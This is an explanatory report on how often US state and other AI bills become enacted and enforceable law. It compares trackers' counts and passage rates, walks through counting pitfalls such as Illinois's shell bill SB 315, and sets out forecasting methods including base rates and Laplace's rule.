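# How often proposed AI laws become enforceable law

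## How a bill becomes a rule that can be enforced

A bill is a written proposal for a law. An AI bill deals with how companies build artificial intelligence, how they or public bodies use it, or what private people may do with it. Most AI bills never become law. US state legislators introduced 1,208 of them in 2025 and enacted 145, or about 12%, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker (a maintained list of bills and their status) run by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislatures for its clients. This is typical of state bills, since MultiState puts the average share enacted across all subjects at under 15%.

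A bill becomes law when it is enacted, but it may not be enforceable yet. It may take effect a year or more after it is signed, or depend on detailed rules that an agency has yet to write, and the legislature may repeal it before anyone has had to obey it. An enacted law is enforceable when its duties are in effect, it carries a penalty or remedy, and an authority or claimant can apply it. Anyone who wants to know whether AI developers will face binding safety rules needs to know the chance that a bill becomes enforceable, which is lower than the chance that it is enacted.

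### From introduction to signature

The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, reduces the procedures of the US state legislatures to six categories in its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). An "introduced" bill has not yet gone to a committee. A bill "in committee" is before the committees of the chamber where it began. It is "in cross chamber" once that chamber has voted for it and sent it to the other one, and "in cross committee" while the second chamber's committees have it. "Passed" means that both chambers have approved the bill, and "signed" means that the governor has approved it too.

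Committees largely decide which bills advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the federal process. Each committee receives far more bills than it could examine, and its chair picks the few that get attention. The chair may hold a hearing, where witnesses speak for and against the bill, but a bill can advance without one. The more important step is the markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority, so forecasters can treat a scheduled markup as evidence that the committee will report the bill.

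A reported bill still needs time on the floor, and many never get it. In the House of Representatives, party leaders either bring a bill up under a fast procedure that requires two thirds of those voting, or set special terms that let it pass with a simple majority. In the Senate, a simple majority can pass a bill, but ending debate on it usually takes three fifths of the chamber, normally 60 senators, so in practice most federal AI bills need votes from both parties.

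The IAPP's map omits the next step, reconciliation, in which both chambers must approve identical text. The Congressional Research Service notes that the second chamber usually accepts what the first one sent. Otherwise, the two send amended versions back and forth or appoint a joint conference committee to write a compromise. The second chamber may even replace the text with a proposal on another topic, making the bill a "vehicle bill" that keeps its number but has different contents. Tracking a bill reliably therefore requires reading its text as well as following its number.

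The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in certain circumstances. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does. In most states, a bill also becomes law if the governor doesn't act on it. MultiState counts only eleven states where inaction after the legislature adjourns kills the bill, which is called a pocket veto. Since some bills become law without a signature, the IAPP's last category is better read as "enacted".

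The six boxes fit the European Union badly because its process is different. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on one text in up to three rounds of examination, called readings, according to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*. The European Parliament says negotiators from the three institutions settle the text in meetings called trilogues. A conciliation committee exists for the third reading, but Parliament reports that the two institutions agreed every file in the 2019–2024 term without reaching that stage. No president or governor can veto the agreed text.

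### From signature to enforcement

A law's duties begin on its effective date. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *Tracking Key Legislative Protocol Issues*, the usual state default is 60 or 90 days after enactment or after the legislature adjourns, though a bill can name its own date. Dozens of Colorado laws, including one on AI in health care, took effect on 12 August 2026. Wilson (2026), in *Dozens of New Colorado Laws Went Into Effect Yesterday*, explains that the state's 90-day wait gives citizens time to petition for a referendum. A bill with a "safety clause" can take effect without that wait.

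Some laws also need implementing rules, in which an agency turns a general instruction into specific requirements a company can follow. California's privacy law contained little more than a placeholder on automated decision-making until regulators finished their rules, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Those rules apply only from 1 January 2027, the same day a new Colorado law on automated decisions takes effect. Less than three months before that date, business groups were still asking Colorado's attorney general to revise the state's proposed rules, partly because they left so little time to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

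The last step is the first enforcement action, when an authority opens a case or, where the statute allows private suits, an injured person files one. A law can be enforceable for years before either happens. The first case is evidence of how a regulator interprets the law and how much it prioritizes enforcement, but the law binds companies from the day someone could bring a case.

A signed law may never take effect, and its text may still change. The IAPP's chart of March 2026 listed the Colorado AI Act of 2024 as signed, though it had not taken effect and never would. The chart also listed a signed New York law on frontier models, the most capable AI models. According to a footnote, the legislature was to amend that law under a deal with the governor.

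### Where proposals fail

- No hearing: the committee chair never takes the bill up. MultiState finds that most state bills peter out in some such way and never face a rejection.
- A lost vote: a committee or chamber votes the bill down, or its supporters cannot find the votes to end debate.
- The end of a session: the legislature adjourns before finishing, and its rules don't let the bill continue.
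- An election: a parliament dissolves with the bill still pending, as happened to Britain's smoking and vaping ban in May 2024, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.
- A veto: the president or governor refuses the bill, and the legislature doesn't override.
- Withdrawal: the proposer takes it back. The Commission did this to its AI Liability Directive in October 2025, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records.
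- Later repeal: the legislature removes the law after enacting it. Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act on 14 May 2026, the date given in LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).
- A court order: a judge blocks the law. A presidential order of late 2025 created a Justice Department task force to target state AI laws, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*.
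- Preemption: a higher level of government overrides the law. A House draft would do this to state AI laws for three years, by the account in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported a Senate draft that would also override them.

The two preemption drafts are themselves proposals, and have to get through Congress like anything else.

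### What happens to unfinished bills

Bills often fail because they run out of time, and when that happens depends on the legislature. A bill still in committee on the last day of a session may have another year to pass, or it may expire that day.

Most US states have two-year legislative terms that begin in odd-numbered years. Of the 44 states that entered the second year of a term in 2026, MultiState counts 23 with carryover, a rule that lets unfinished bills continue into the second year. In the other 21, bills that had not passed by the end of 2025 lapsed and had to be reintroduced. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a bill that fails there ordinarily can't be reintroduced for two years. Sessions range from 30 days in New Mexico in 2026 to the whole year in Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania, MultiState reports.

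In California, a bill introduced in the first year can carry over into the second, but it must pass its original chamber by 31 January of the second year or that chamber may no longer act on it (Micheli, 2022, *The Return of Carryover Bills*). Many states also set a crossover deadline within a session, the date by which a bill must have left its first chamber.

A bill can still pass after missing one of these deadlines. Iowa legislators revive late bills by sending them to tax and spending committees, which are exempt from the cutoffs. Washington exempts bills certified as necessary to implement the budget. In any legislature, a sponsor can add the text of a stalled bill to one that is still moving. A forecaster should therefore give a bill that has missed its deadline a near-zero but nonzero chance of becoming law.

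Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill carries over from the first year to the second without any special rule. Bills not enacted by the end of the second year expire (Library of Congress, 2020), and a sponsor who wants to try again must introduce a new one.

Prorogation formally ends a session of parliament, and dissolution ends the whole parliament before an election. In Britain, prorogation stops nearly all business, according to the UK Parliament, but some bills can continue into the next session. *Carrying Over Bills* (2024), a guide for government drafters by the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, sets out the House of Commons procedure. A minister can move to carry over a bill that the government introduced. The House can do this only once per bill, and the bill then lapses twelve months after its first reading unless members extend the period. A private member's bill, which an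 individual legislator introduces, cannot be carried over.

No public bill survives a dissolution except a hybrid bill, a special type that affects particular private interests. Two government bills that began in the House of Lords, one on sentencing and one on the Birmingham Commonwealth Games, were carried over into the short session of autumn 2019 but fell when Parliament was dissolved for the election. Before a dissolution, the parties may agree to rush some bills through in a period called the wash-up, which lasted two days in May 2024. A government that returns to office can introduce the same text again, but the bill has to repeat every stage.

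In the EU, a proposal can survive an election. Parliament's unfinished business formally lapses at the last sitting before the vote, but the new Parliament's leadership, the Conference of Presidents, can resume it and often does. Grošek (2024), in *Unfinished business from the ninth term*, counted about 174 ordinary legislative files still open in July 2024. After the 2019 election, the Conference resumed 37 ordinary files on which Parliament had not yet taken a first position, plus 71 under various procedures, and asked the Commission to withdraw only 12.

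The equivalent list for 2024 appears in the Council of the EU's *European Parliament* (2024), a note that passes on a letter from Parliament's president. The files to resume include the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022 to adapt civil liability rules to AI, and a 2004 proposal on trade with northern Cyprus that had been pending through four elections. The new Commission decided to drop the AI directive less than a year after the letter. Its case suggests that forecasters of EU law should worry less about elections than about which proposals a new Commission will drop.

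### Putting a number on it

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that ended in a particular outcome. Those past cases are the reference class, and choosing them takes most of the judgment. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened.

Take an invented legislature that has considered 400 AI bills and enacted 60 of them, or 15%. Suppose the bill to forecast would place a duty on AI companies. Many of the 400 only set up study groups or dealt with the government's own use of AI, which is easier to agree on, so they may be a misleading guide. Only 100 placed duties on companies, and their record looks like this:

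| Bills placing duties on companies | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 100 | |
| Passed the first chamber | 25 | 25% |
| Enacted | 10 | 40% |
| Enacted with the main duty intact | 6 | 60% |
| Enforceable by the chosen date | 3 | 50% |

With this narrower reference class, the base rate of enactment is 10%. For a bill that has already passed the first chamber, the rate is 40% (10 out of 25). The estimate is higher because the forecaster knows more about the bill's progress, even though its content is the same.

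The full forecast multiplies three factors:

P(enforceable by the date) = P(enacted) × P(main duty survives | enacted) × P(enforceable by the date | enacted, main duty survives)

The vertical bar means "given". For a newly introduced bill in the example, the product is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 3%. For one that has cleared the first chamber, it is 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 12%. The first factor covers every failure that stops a bill before enactment. The second covers dilution, the removal or weakening of a bill's main duties before enactment. A diluted bill still becomes law, so dilution doesn't look like failure. The third covers repeal, court orders, preemption and delay.

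The three factors don't have to be independent, but each must be conditional on the ones before it. Sponsors often cut a duty to win votes. If 90% of the bills still pending in the example had their main duty intact, using that figure instead of the 60% for enacted bills would wrongly raise the forecast from 3% to 4.5%, because it would count strong bills that were never going to pass in that form.

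Narrow reference classes can have too few cases. The last factor in the table is based on six laws. If one more of them had taken effect in time, the factor would be 67% instead of 50%, and the forecast for a new bill would be 4%. The choice of cutoff date can matter even more. Colorado's law on automated decisions starts on 1 January 2027, so its third factor is zero if the cutoff is the end of 2026, but may be high if the cutoff is a few months later.

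## Deciding what to count as an AI bill and as success

Real legislatures have no agreed list of AI bills like the invented legislature's list of 400. Several organisations have published counts of the AI laws that US states had passed by some point in 2025, and their totals run from 6 to 219. The organisations disagree about which bills concern AI, what a bill must do to succeed, and when to stop counting. A forecaster who uses one organisation's passage rate (bills enacted divided by bills introduced) also adopts its decisions on these questions.

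### What each tracker counts

MultiState has one of the broadest rules for what counts as an AI bill. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 laws from 1,208 bills for the full year, one law fewer than MultiState's running tracker. The list includes study groups, budget items for AI education, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Most of the laws require little or nothing of AI companies. Of the 144, 67 concern deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), and only 28 place specific duties on private developers or on deployers, the businesses that use AI systems.

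*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) covers 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies technology policy, wanted the list to be relevant to companies, so it left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and whole subjects such as elections and housing. The report lists 20 bills as "enacted", but it uses the word for any bill that both chambers have passed. Governors had signed only 11 of the 20.

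IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) is narrower still. It covers only bills that apply to private organisations across sectors, which excludes bills on AI in health care and on the government's own AI. It also excludes bills to set up task forces, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Tracking US State AI Governance Legislation*. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a fact-check for the Consumer Federation of America, reports that 6 of the 56 bills in the tracker's July 2025 update had passed. The Vanderbilt AI Law Lab's database, which draws on state legislative records and includes AI bills of every kind, had counted 219 laws from 1,065 bills by 11 August, according to the same article.

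The Transparency Coalition (2025), a non-profit that supports AI legislation, counted 73 laws from nearly 600 bills by late October. Its announcement gives no rule for which bills it included, but the examples suggest a broad one, since they range from laws on deepfakes and chatbots to bans on foreign AI systems on state computers.

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, sorts 386 bills into three themes, using a list current to 20 October 2025. In governance, the smallest theme, 44 of 114 bills passed. In transparency, the largest, 15.5% passed, and the share was lower in the third. If each bill belongs to only one theme, these figures imply that between 66 and 86 of the 386 passed.

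*State Technology Policy Report 2025*, from New York University's Center on Technology Policy (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), counts 159 AI laws, on subjects from government use to the most capable models, and puts data centers in a separate category. Its summary doesn't give a matching number of bills introduced, so a passage rate can't be calculated from it.

| Count | What it includes | Cut-off in 2025 | Bills | Laws | Rate |
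|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Almost any bill related to AI | Year end | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| Vanderbilt, from Winters and Weiland | AI bills of every kind | 11 August | 1,065 | 219 | 20.6% |
| Transparency Coalition | AI-related bills, no rule given | Late October | Nearly 600 | 73 | About 12% |
| Brookings, from Denford and colleagues | About 20 categories of AI bill | 20 October | 386 | 66 to 86 | 17% to 22% |
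| Future of Privacy Forum, from Gluck and colleagues | Bills that could affect private-sector AI | September | 210 | 20 passed, 11 of them signed | 9.5%, or 5.2% if signed |
| IAPP, from Winters and Weiland | Private-sector bills that cut across sectors | July | 56 | 6 | 10.7% |
| NYU, from Brennen and colleagues | AI laws, without data centers | Year end | No count | 159 | None |

Even the number of states that passed AI laws depends on the list. The Transparency Coalition found AI laws in 27 states. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports roughly 100 laws across 38 states, and NYU counted 46 states.

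### Why the rates are closer than the totals

The longest list has more than twenty times as many bills as the shortest, yet four of the six rates fall between 9.5% and about 12%. This is partly because a stricter rule for what counts as an AI bill reduces the number of laws as well as the number of bills. If the removed bills passed about as often as the rest, the rate changes little. The Transparency Coalition's list has half as many bills as MultiState's and half as many laws. If every bill on it were also on MultiState's list, the roughly 600 bills it leaves out would have produced 71 laws, also about 12%.

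The rest is partly luck, because the counts contain errors that offset each other. The Future of Privacy Forum's figure has one error in each direction. It includes nine bills that were still waiting for a governor's signature, which pushes the rate up. At least six of the nine became law. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* gives signature dates for three, and MultiState lists three more. The remaining three, California's SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064, are missing from MultiState's list of laws with duties for AI companies. If all three failed, the count falls from 20 to 17, or 8.1% of 210.

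The denominator, by contrast, lowers the rate, because the 210 bills include some that deal only with government use of AI, while the 20 laws do not. According to the supplement by Gluck and colleagues, about 76% of the bills they tracked, or roughly 160, would put obligations on industry. With 160 as the denominator, the rate is 10.6% for 17 laws and 12.5% for 20. In July, an earlier edition, the Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025), counted 22 laws from the same 210 bills, more than in the autumn, because it also counted laws with indirect effects on companies.

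A more serious problem with the IAPP figure is that most of the six laws probably date from 2024. The tracker's October 2025 version lists seven laws. One is California's SB 53, which the governor signed in late September, so the other six are presumably the ones Winters and Weiland saw in July. Four of those six are from 2024: the Colorado AI Act, Utah's AI Policy Act and two California laws. The IAPP chart for 2026 is headed "Laws signed (to date)", which fits a running list better than an annual one. If the 50 unsuccessful bills were all from 2025, the rate for that year was 2 out of 52, or about 4%.

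The Brookings and Vanderbilt rates are outliers, and neither is a safe starting point. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Brookings tracker held 260 measures on 27 June 2025, of which 22, or 8.5%, had passed. New laws are unlikely to explain a jump from 22 to at least 66 in under four months, because most legislatures had adjourned. The period covered may have changed. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 385 bills both as legislation from January 2023 through October 2025 and as legislation from the 2025 session. If the longer period is right, 17% to 22% is not a rate for 2025.

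Vanderbilt found 75 more laws by August than MultiState found by December, and from fewer bills. One likely reason is that a database with no filter includes budgets and other must-pass bills that mention AI but pass for unrelated reasons.

So the rates clustered around 10% to 12% describe AI bills in general fairly well, but they are weak evidence about any particular kind. For private-sector mandates (legal duties on companies that develop or use AI), the rate is roughly 8%. Gluck and colleagues sorted a list of bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures and found that about 30% would oblige industry to do something. Applying that share to MultiState's total of 1,208 bills gives about 364 proposed mandates, to compare with the 28 that MultiState counted as becoming law. This estimate is crude, since two organisations did the sorting, but dividing the 28 laws by all 1,208 bills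 would give a rate of 2.3%, which is too low because most of those bills never proposed such a duty.

### Bills that count twice, or shouldn't count

A companion bill is a matching bill in the other chamber. New York and several other states use them routinely, so legislators there often introduce two bills to get one law. MultiState merges New York's pairs in its list of laws but leaves them separate in its list of introductions, which lowers the enactment rate. If, hypothetically, 150 of the 1,208 bills were duplicates, the rate per proposal would be 144 out of 1,058, or 13.6%. That correction is small nationally, but it would double the rate in a state where every bill has a companion.

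Carryover causes a different kind of double counting. About 130 of the 300 AI bills on one list at the start of February 2026 had carried over from 2025, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). A count that treats them as new records each one as a failure in 2025 and as a new bill in 2026. For example, 100 bills might be introduced in the first year of a term, of which 10 pass, 40 die and 50 carry over. If 5 of those 50 pass in the second year, the rate is 10% in both years, but 15% of the original bills became law within the term, and that is the rate to use in a forecast for the whole term.

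The JD Supra list also shows why comparing one tracker's totals across years can mislead. Its compilers narrowed their scope between 2025 and 2026, so a change in the totals could reflect the narrower scope as easily as a change in legislative activity. Session calendars also complicate yearly counts. Virginia's ran across 2024 and 2025, and two of the laws in MultiState's November list for 2025 were signed in 2024.

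Omnibus bills, which bundle many subjects together, make AI rules look easier to pass than they are. New York's budget for 2026 contained safeguards for AI companions, chatbots that simulate a personal relationship, and both Gluck and colleagues and MultiState count it as an AI law. The same budget made companies disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price. Counting bills therefore gives one success and counting rules gives two, but neither total is much evidence of how a free-standing chatbot bill would have done, because a state has to pass a budget. It is sensible to count the rule as enacted, note that it passed as part of a budget, and leave it out when estimating how often ordinary bills pass.

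Anyone counting AI bills also has to decide whether to include resolutions. Many only express an opinion or honour someone, and they pass easily. Others have practical effect. Delaware, for example, used a joint resolution, HJR 7, to set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for testing AI agents. Gluck and colleagues describe it as enacted but don't include it among their 20 laws. A forecast of binding duties should count a measure only if it requires a company to do something, whatever the legislature calls it.

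The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, warns that its bulk data supplier has no standard classification of bill stages across states. A person therefore has to decide whether "enrolled" in one state's records means the same as "passed" in another's.

### Following the proposal instead of the bill number

Following a bill by its number would have given a forecaster the wrong answer in Illinois in 2026. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in February. It gathered co-sponsors but never left committee, and the Senate kept extending its deadline. When the last extension ran out on 22 May, the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, which controls what the Senate considers. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) records that as the last action, which in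 most years would suggest that the bill had failed.

The Senate had passed an act of the same name the day before, as SB 315.

| Date | SB 3312 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | | Introduced as a technical change to a loan law |
| 11 April 2025 | | Returned to the Assignments Committee |
| 3 February 2026 | Introduced as the AI Safety Measures Act | |
| 7 May 2026 | | Assignments Committee releases it |
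| 11 May 2026 | | Edly-Allen files the first amendment |
| 21 May 2026 | | Senate adopts four amendments and passes the bill, 52–5 |
| 22 May 2026 | Returned to the Assignments Committee | |
| 27 May 2026 | | House passes it, 110–0 |
| 29 May 2026 | | Passage complete in both houses |
| 6 July 2026 | | Governor signs it |

As introduced, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025) had nothing to do with AI and would only have tidied up the section that names the Predatory Loan Prevention Act. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* then replaced everything after the enacting clause, the formal opening of a bill, with the AI act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the source of the dates and votes above, still lists the bill as "BUSINESS-TECH", so a search of titles for "artificial intelligence" would have missed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the amended bill, as Dougherty (2026)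 reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, and it is now Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The final text adds yearly outside audits, among other changes, to what was in SB 3312, but it is recognisably the same proposal from the same senator.

SB 315 was a vehicle bill, known in Illinois as a shell bill. The Caucus Blog (2025) explains that legislative leaders file these bills, which often add or delete a single word, before the deadline for new bills and fill them in later. Every bill needs readings on three separate days in each chamber, and a shell bill can complete some of those before it has any real content. SB 315 had its second reading in March 2025, fourteen months before it became an AI bill.

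This is ordinary practice in Illinois. *Last-Minute Amendments Transform Illinois Bills* (2026), from the law firm Rock Fusco & Connelly, describes many measures that moved this way in the 2026 session. The Illinois Policy Institute, an advocacy group that objects to the practice, counted 30 former shells among the 416 bills that passed both chambers in one session (*Illinois lawmakers pass almost 100 bills on final day*). That is about 7%, and it leaves out bills that had real content before being rewritten.

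The Illinois act's effect on the success rate depends on how bills are counted. A list of AI bills drawn up in March 2026 would have included only SB 3312 and recorded 0 successes out of 1. A tracker that added SB 315 in May would show 1 out of 2, while counting by proposal gives 1 out of 1. SB 315 also dates from January 2025, so a study of bills by year of introduction would classify it as a 2025 bill that took eighteen months. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) handles this well by keeping one timeline from the loan bill to the date the AI act takes effect. Anyone building a base rate can similarly give each proposal its own identifier, attach every bill number it has had, and check the text again in the last two weeks of the session.

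### Counts taken before the year is over

Counting pending bills as failures makes the enactment rate too low, because those bills are still undecided. Winters and Weiland write that the 846 unsigned bills in the Vanderbilt database had stalled, been voted down or been vetoed, but the data stopped on 11 August, when several legislatures were still at work. California's governor didn't sign SB 53 until 29 September, and he signed the state's companion chatbot law and a law on AI liability on 13 October. MultiState noted that seven states were still in session in late November.

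Leaving out active bills can be worse than counting them as failures. Of the 114 bills in the Brookings governance theme, 44 had passed, 64 were still active, and 6 had failed. The passage rate is 39% if the active bills count as failures and 88% if they are left out. The 88% is useless as a forecast, because a bill can pass at any point in a session, while most failures aren't official until the session ends.

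Part-year counts can also distort which laws seem to pass. Winters and Weiland found that 62% of the laws signed by August came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024, and that California ranked only twelfth. Many Republican-led legislatures finish in spring, while California signs its laws in autumn. Gluck and colleagues saw the same effect in their data, where Republicans had sponsored close to 75% of the enacted measures before California enacted its many bills, and about 41% afterward.

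The cleanest solution is to use only legislatures that have adjourned. When a forecaster needs a national figure sooner, an earlier year can supply a correction. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that NYU had counted 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025 and 159 by the end of that year, so 76% of the year's laws had arrived by midyear. By 1 July 2026 the count was 109. If the same share holds:

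109 ÷ (121 ÷ 159) ≈ 143 laws in 2026

Adding the 38 laws that came in the second half of 2025 instead gives 147. That may be closer, because Texas and the three other states that meet only in odd-numbered years tend to finish early, so without them a larger share of the 2026 total should come late. But the midterm elections could reduce the number of late laws by drawing legislators home to campaign. Because there are only a few dozen late laws, random error alone widens the range to roughly 125 to 160 if they arrive independently of one another.

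The 109 excludes the Illinois act, which passed both houses in May but was signed five days after the cut-off. The 143 should be compared with the annual count NYU publishes each December, because any other tracker's total would use a different inclusion rule. Calculating a passage rate from the 143 would also require a count of 2026 bills under NYU's own definition.

### Rates from a handful of cases

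A narrow reference class may contain no successes at all. Suppose that legislators have introduced 20 bills of some kind and none has passed. The observed rate is zero, but nobody should forecast that the next one has no chance. A standard remedy, called Laplace's rule of succession, is to estimate the chance of success as

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

where k is the number of successes and n the number of cases. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For 0 out of 20 it gives 1 ÷ 22, or 4.5%.

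The interval around that estimate matters more than the estimate. The formula assumes, before any evidence, that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After k successes in n cases, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. For 0 out of 20, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.1% to 16%. Most spreadsheets can compute the ends with BETA.INV(0.025, 1, 21) and BETA.INV(0.975, 1, 21). Twenty straight failures are therefore compatible with a true rate above MultiState's 12%.

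The adjustment makes little difference in large samples. It moves MultiState's 144 out of 1,208 from 11.9% to 12.0%. The IAPP's rate, if its record really is 2 out of 52, rises from 3.8% to 5.6%, with an interval from about 1% to 13%.

The rule has a weakness for this purpose. With no cases at all it returns 50%, which is absurdly generous for a state bill. A better version borrows its imaginary cases from a wider class:

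(k + m × p) ÷ (n + m)

Here p is the rate in the wider class and m is the number of imaginary cases. With p at 12% and m at 10, the estimate for 0 out of 20 is 1.2 ÷ 30, or 4%. With m at 2, the estimate drops to about 1%. Choosing m means judging how closely the narrow class resembles the wide one, and a forecaster should try more than one value.

Both versions also treat bills as independent cases, which they often aren't. If twenty copies of one model bill fail because the same trade association opposed them all, that is closer to one failure than to twenty.

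The estimated passage rate depends on which bills are counted in n. Brennen and colleagues report that all of the "dozens" of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems) failed in 2025. MultiState, which tracked the same legislatures that year but used a stricter definition, counted about a dozen bills that would have placed broad duties on deployers, and none of the discrimination bills passed. Zero out of 12 gives an estimate of 7%, with an interval that reaches 25%. If "dozens" means 36, the estimate is under 3% and the interval stops below 10%.

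### Writing the question down

All of this has to be settled before anyone estimates a probability, and the place to settle it is the wording of the question. Michigan is a useful example, because legislators there introduced a bill on the most capable AI models in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). A badly formed question would be:

> Will Michigan pass an AI safety bill in 2027?

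"Pass" could mean a vote in one chamber, a vote in both or a signature. "AI safety bill" could cover a law on catastrophic risk, a warning label on a chatbot or a commission to study the subject. Two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen in Michigan and still give very different answers. Naming a bill number would make the question precise but would invite the Illinois mistake. A well-formed version takes longer to read:

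> Will Michigan enact a law between 1 January and 31 December 2027 that requires developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and that sets a civil penalty for violations? A law counts regardless of its bill number or original subject, even if it is a section of a budget. It also counts whether the governor signs it, lets it become law unsigned, or vetoes it and is overridden. Resolutions, executive orders and study commissions do not count. The answer will be based on the state's official record of public acts.

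The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from the California and New York laws, so there are past cases for comparison. The question covers only enactment, so enforceability needs a separate question with its own date.

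## Starting rates in US states, by year, topic and state

The starting rate for a question like the Michigan one depends on the year, the topic and, most of all, the state. About 12% of the AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 became law. The rate was closer to 8% for bills that would place duties on companies. In Michigan, only 4.4% of the bills introduced in 2025 on any subject had become law by August 2026, according to the *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026).

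### By year

The yearly figures come from three organisations, and the source changes twice.

| Year | AI bills | Laws | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, to September | 191 | 14 | 7.3% | BSA |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% | MultiState |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% | MultiState |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 | No matching count | | Engine |

The 2023 rate is probably too low because the count stopped in September. BSA (2023), a software trade association, published it in a press release on 27 September. *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (Axios, 2024) includes the cutoff, reporting 191 bills in 31 states "by September". *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the same numbers as the total for 2023, which leaves out any bills governors signed in the last three months of the year.

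A later count gives some idea of how many laws are missing. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, found 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 through 2025. Subtracting MultiState's 243 for 2024 and 2025 leaves 33 for 2023, or about 17% of 191 bills. This estimate is rough because Hayden leaves out self-driving vehicles and draws partly on a different list. But a report from Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) found a similar rate for 2019 to 2024, when 142 of nearly 900 AI bills passed, or about 16%.

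So the jump from 7% to 16% between 2023 and 2024 may not be real. The fall from 2024 to 2025 is better supported, because MultiState made both counts. The number of bills nearly doubled, rising by 574, while the number of laws rose by 45, or 45%. The increase in laws was equal to 7.8% of the increase in bills.

*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states for 2026. Dividing the 143 laws projected from NYU's midyear count by 1,500 gives 9.5%, which would continue the decline, but the two numbers come from different lists. A forecaster who knows neither an AI bill's content nor its state could reasonably start with a 10% to 12% chance that it becomes law.

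### What the 2025 laws require

MultiState sorts the 144 laws of 2025 into four classes, according to what they require and of whom.

| Class | Laws | Share of the 144 laws | Share of all 1,208 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes | 67 | 47% | 5.5% |
| Private-sector mandates | 28 | 19% | 2.3% |
| No mandate | 27 | 19% | 2.2% |
| Mandates on government use only | 22 | 15% | 1.8% |

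Most of the deepfake laws punish the person who makes or spreads a fabricated image. The laws without a mandate include one creating a study group in Mississippi and one allowing tests of self-driving vehicles in Connecticut. California's SB 524, a typical law on government use of AI, requires police to disclose when they used AI to write a report.

The classes overlap. MultiState puts Texas's SB 441 in the deepfake class, but the law also imposes a duty on companies, requiring AI apps and websites to take down sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. Some of the private-sector mandates add few new duties for companies. New Mexico's HB 178 requires the state board of nursing to write standards for AI, and Utah's SB 332 mainly extends an existing disclosure law to July 2027.

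Few of the mandates are broad. In November 2025, the private-sector class contained 26 laws, and MultiState described only five as imposing broad duties, four on developers and one on deployers. The other 21 imposed narrow duties, six on developers and 15 on deployers. Those 15 covered subjects such as health insurance reviews, rent-setting software and customer service on food delivery apps. The 26 laws came from 13 states, but California had passed eight and Texas four, so a national rate for mandates depends heavily on those two legislatures.

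For 2023 to 2025, Hayden's memo counts only 33 laws, in 12 states, that put specific duties on developers or deployers. MultiState's list for 2025 alone covers more than 12 states, so the two must use different criteria. Subtracting MultiState's 2025 count from Hayden's total would therefore not give a reliable count for 2023 and 2024.

### The rate for bills that would bind companies

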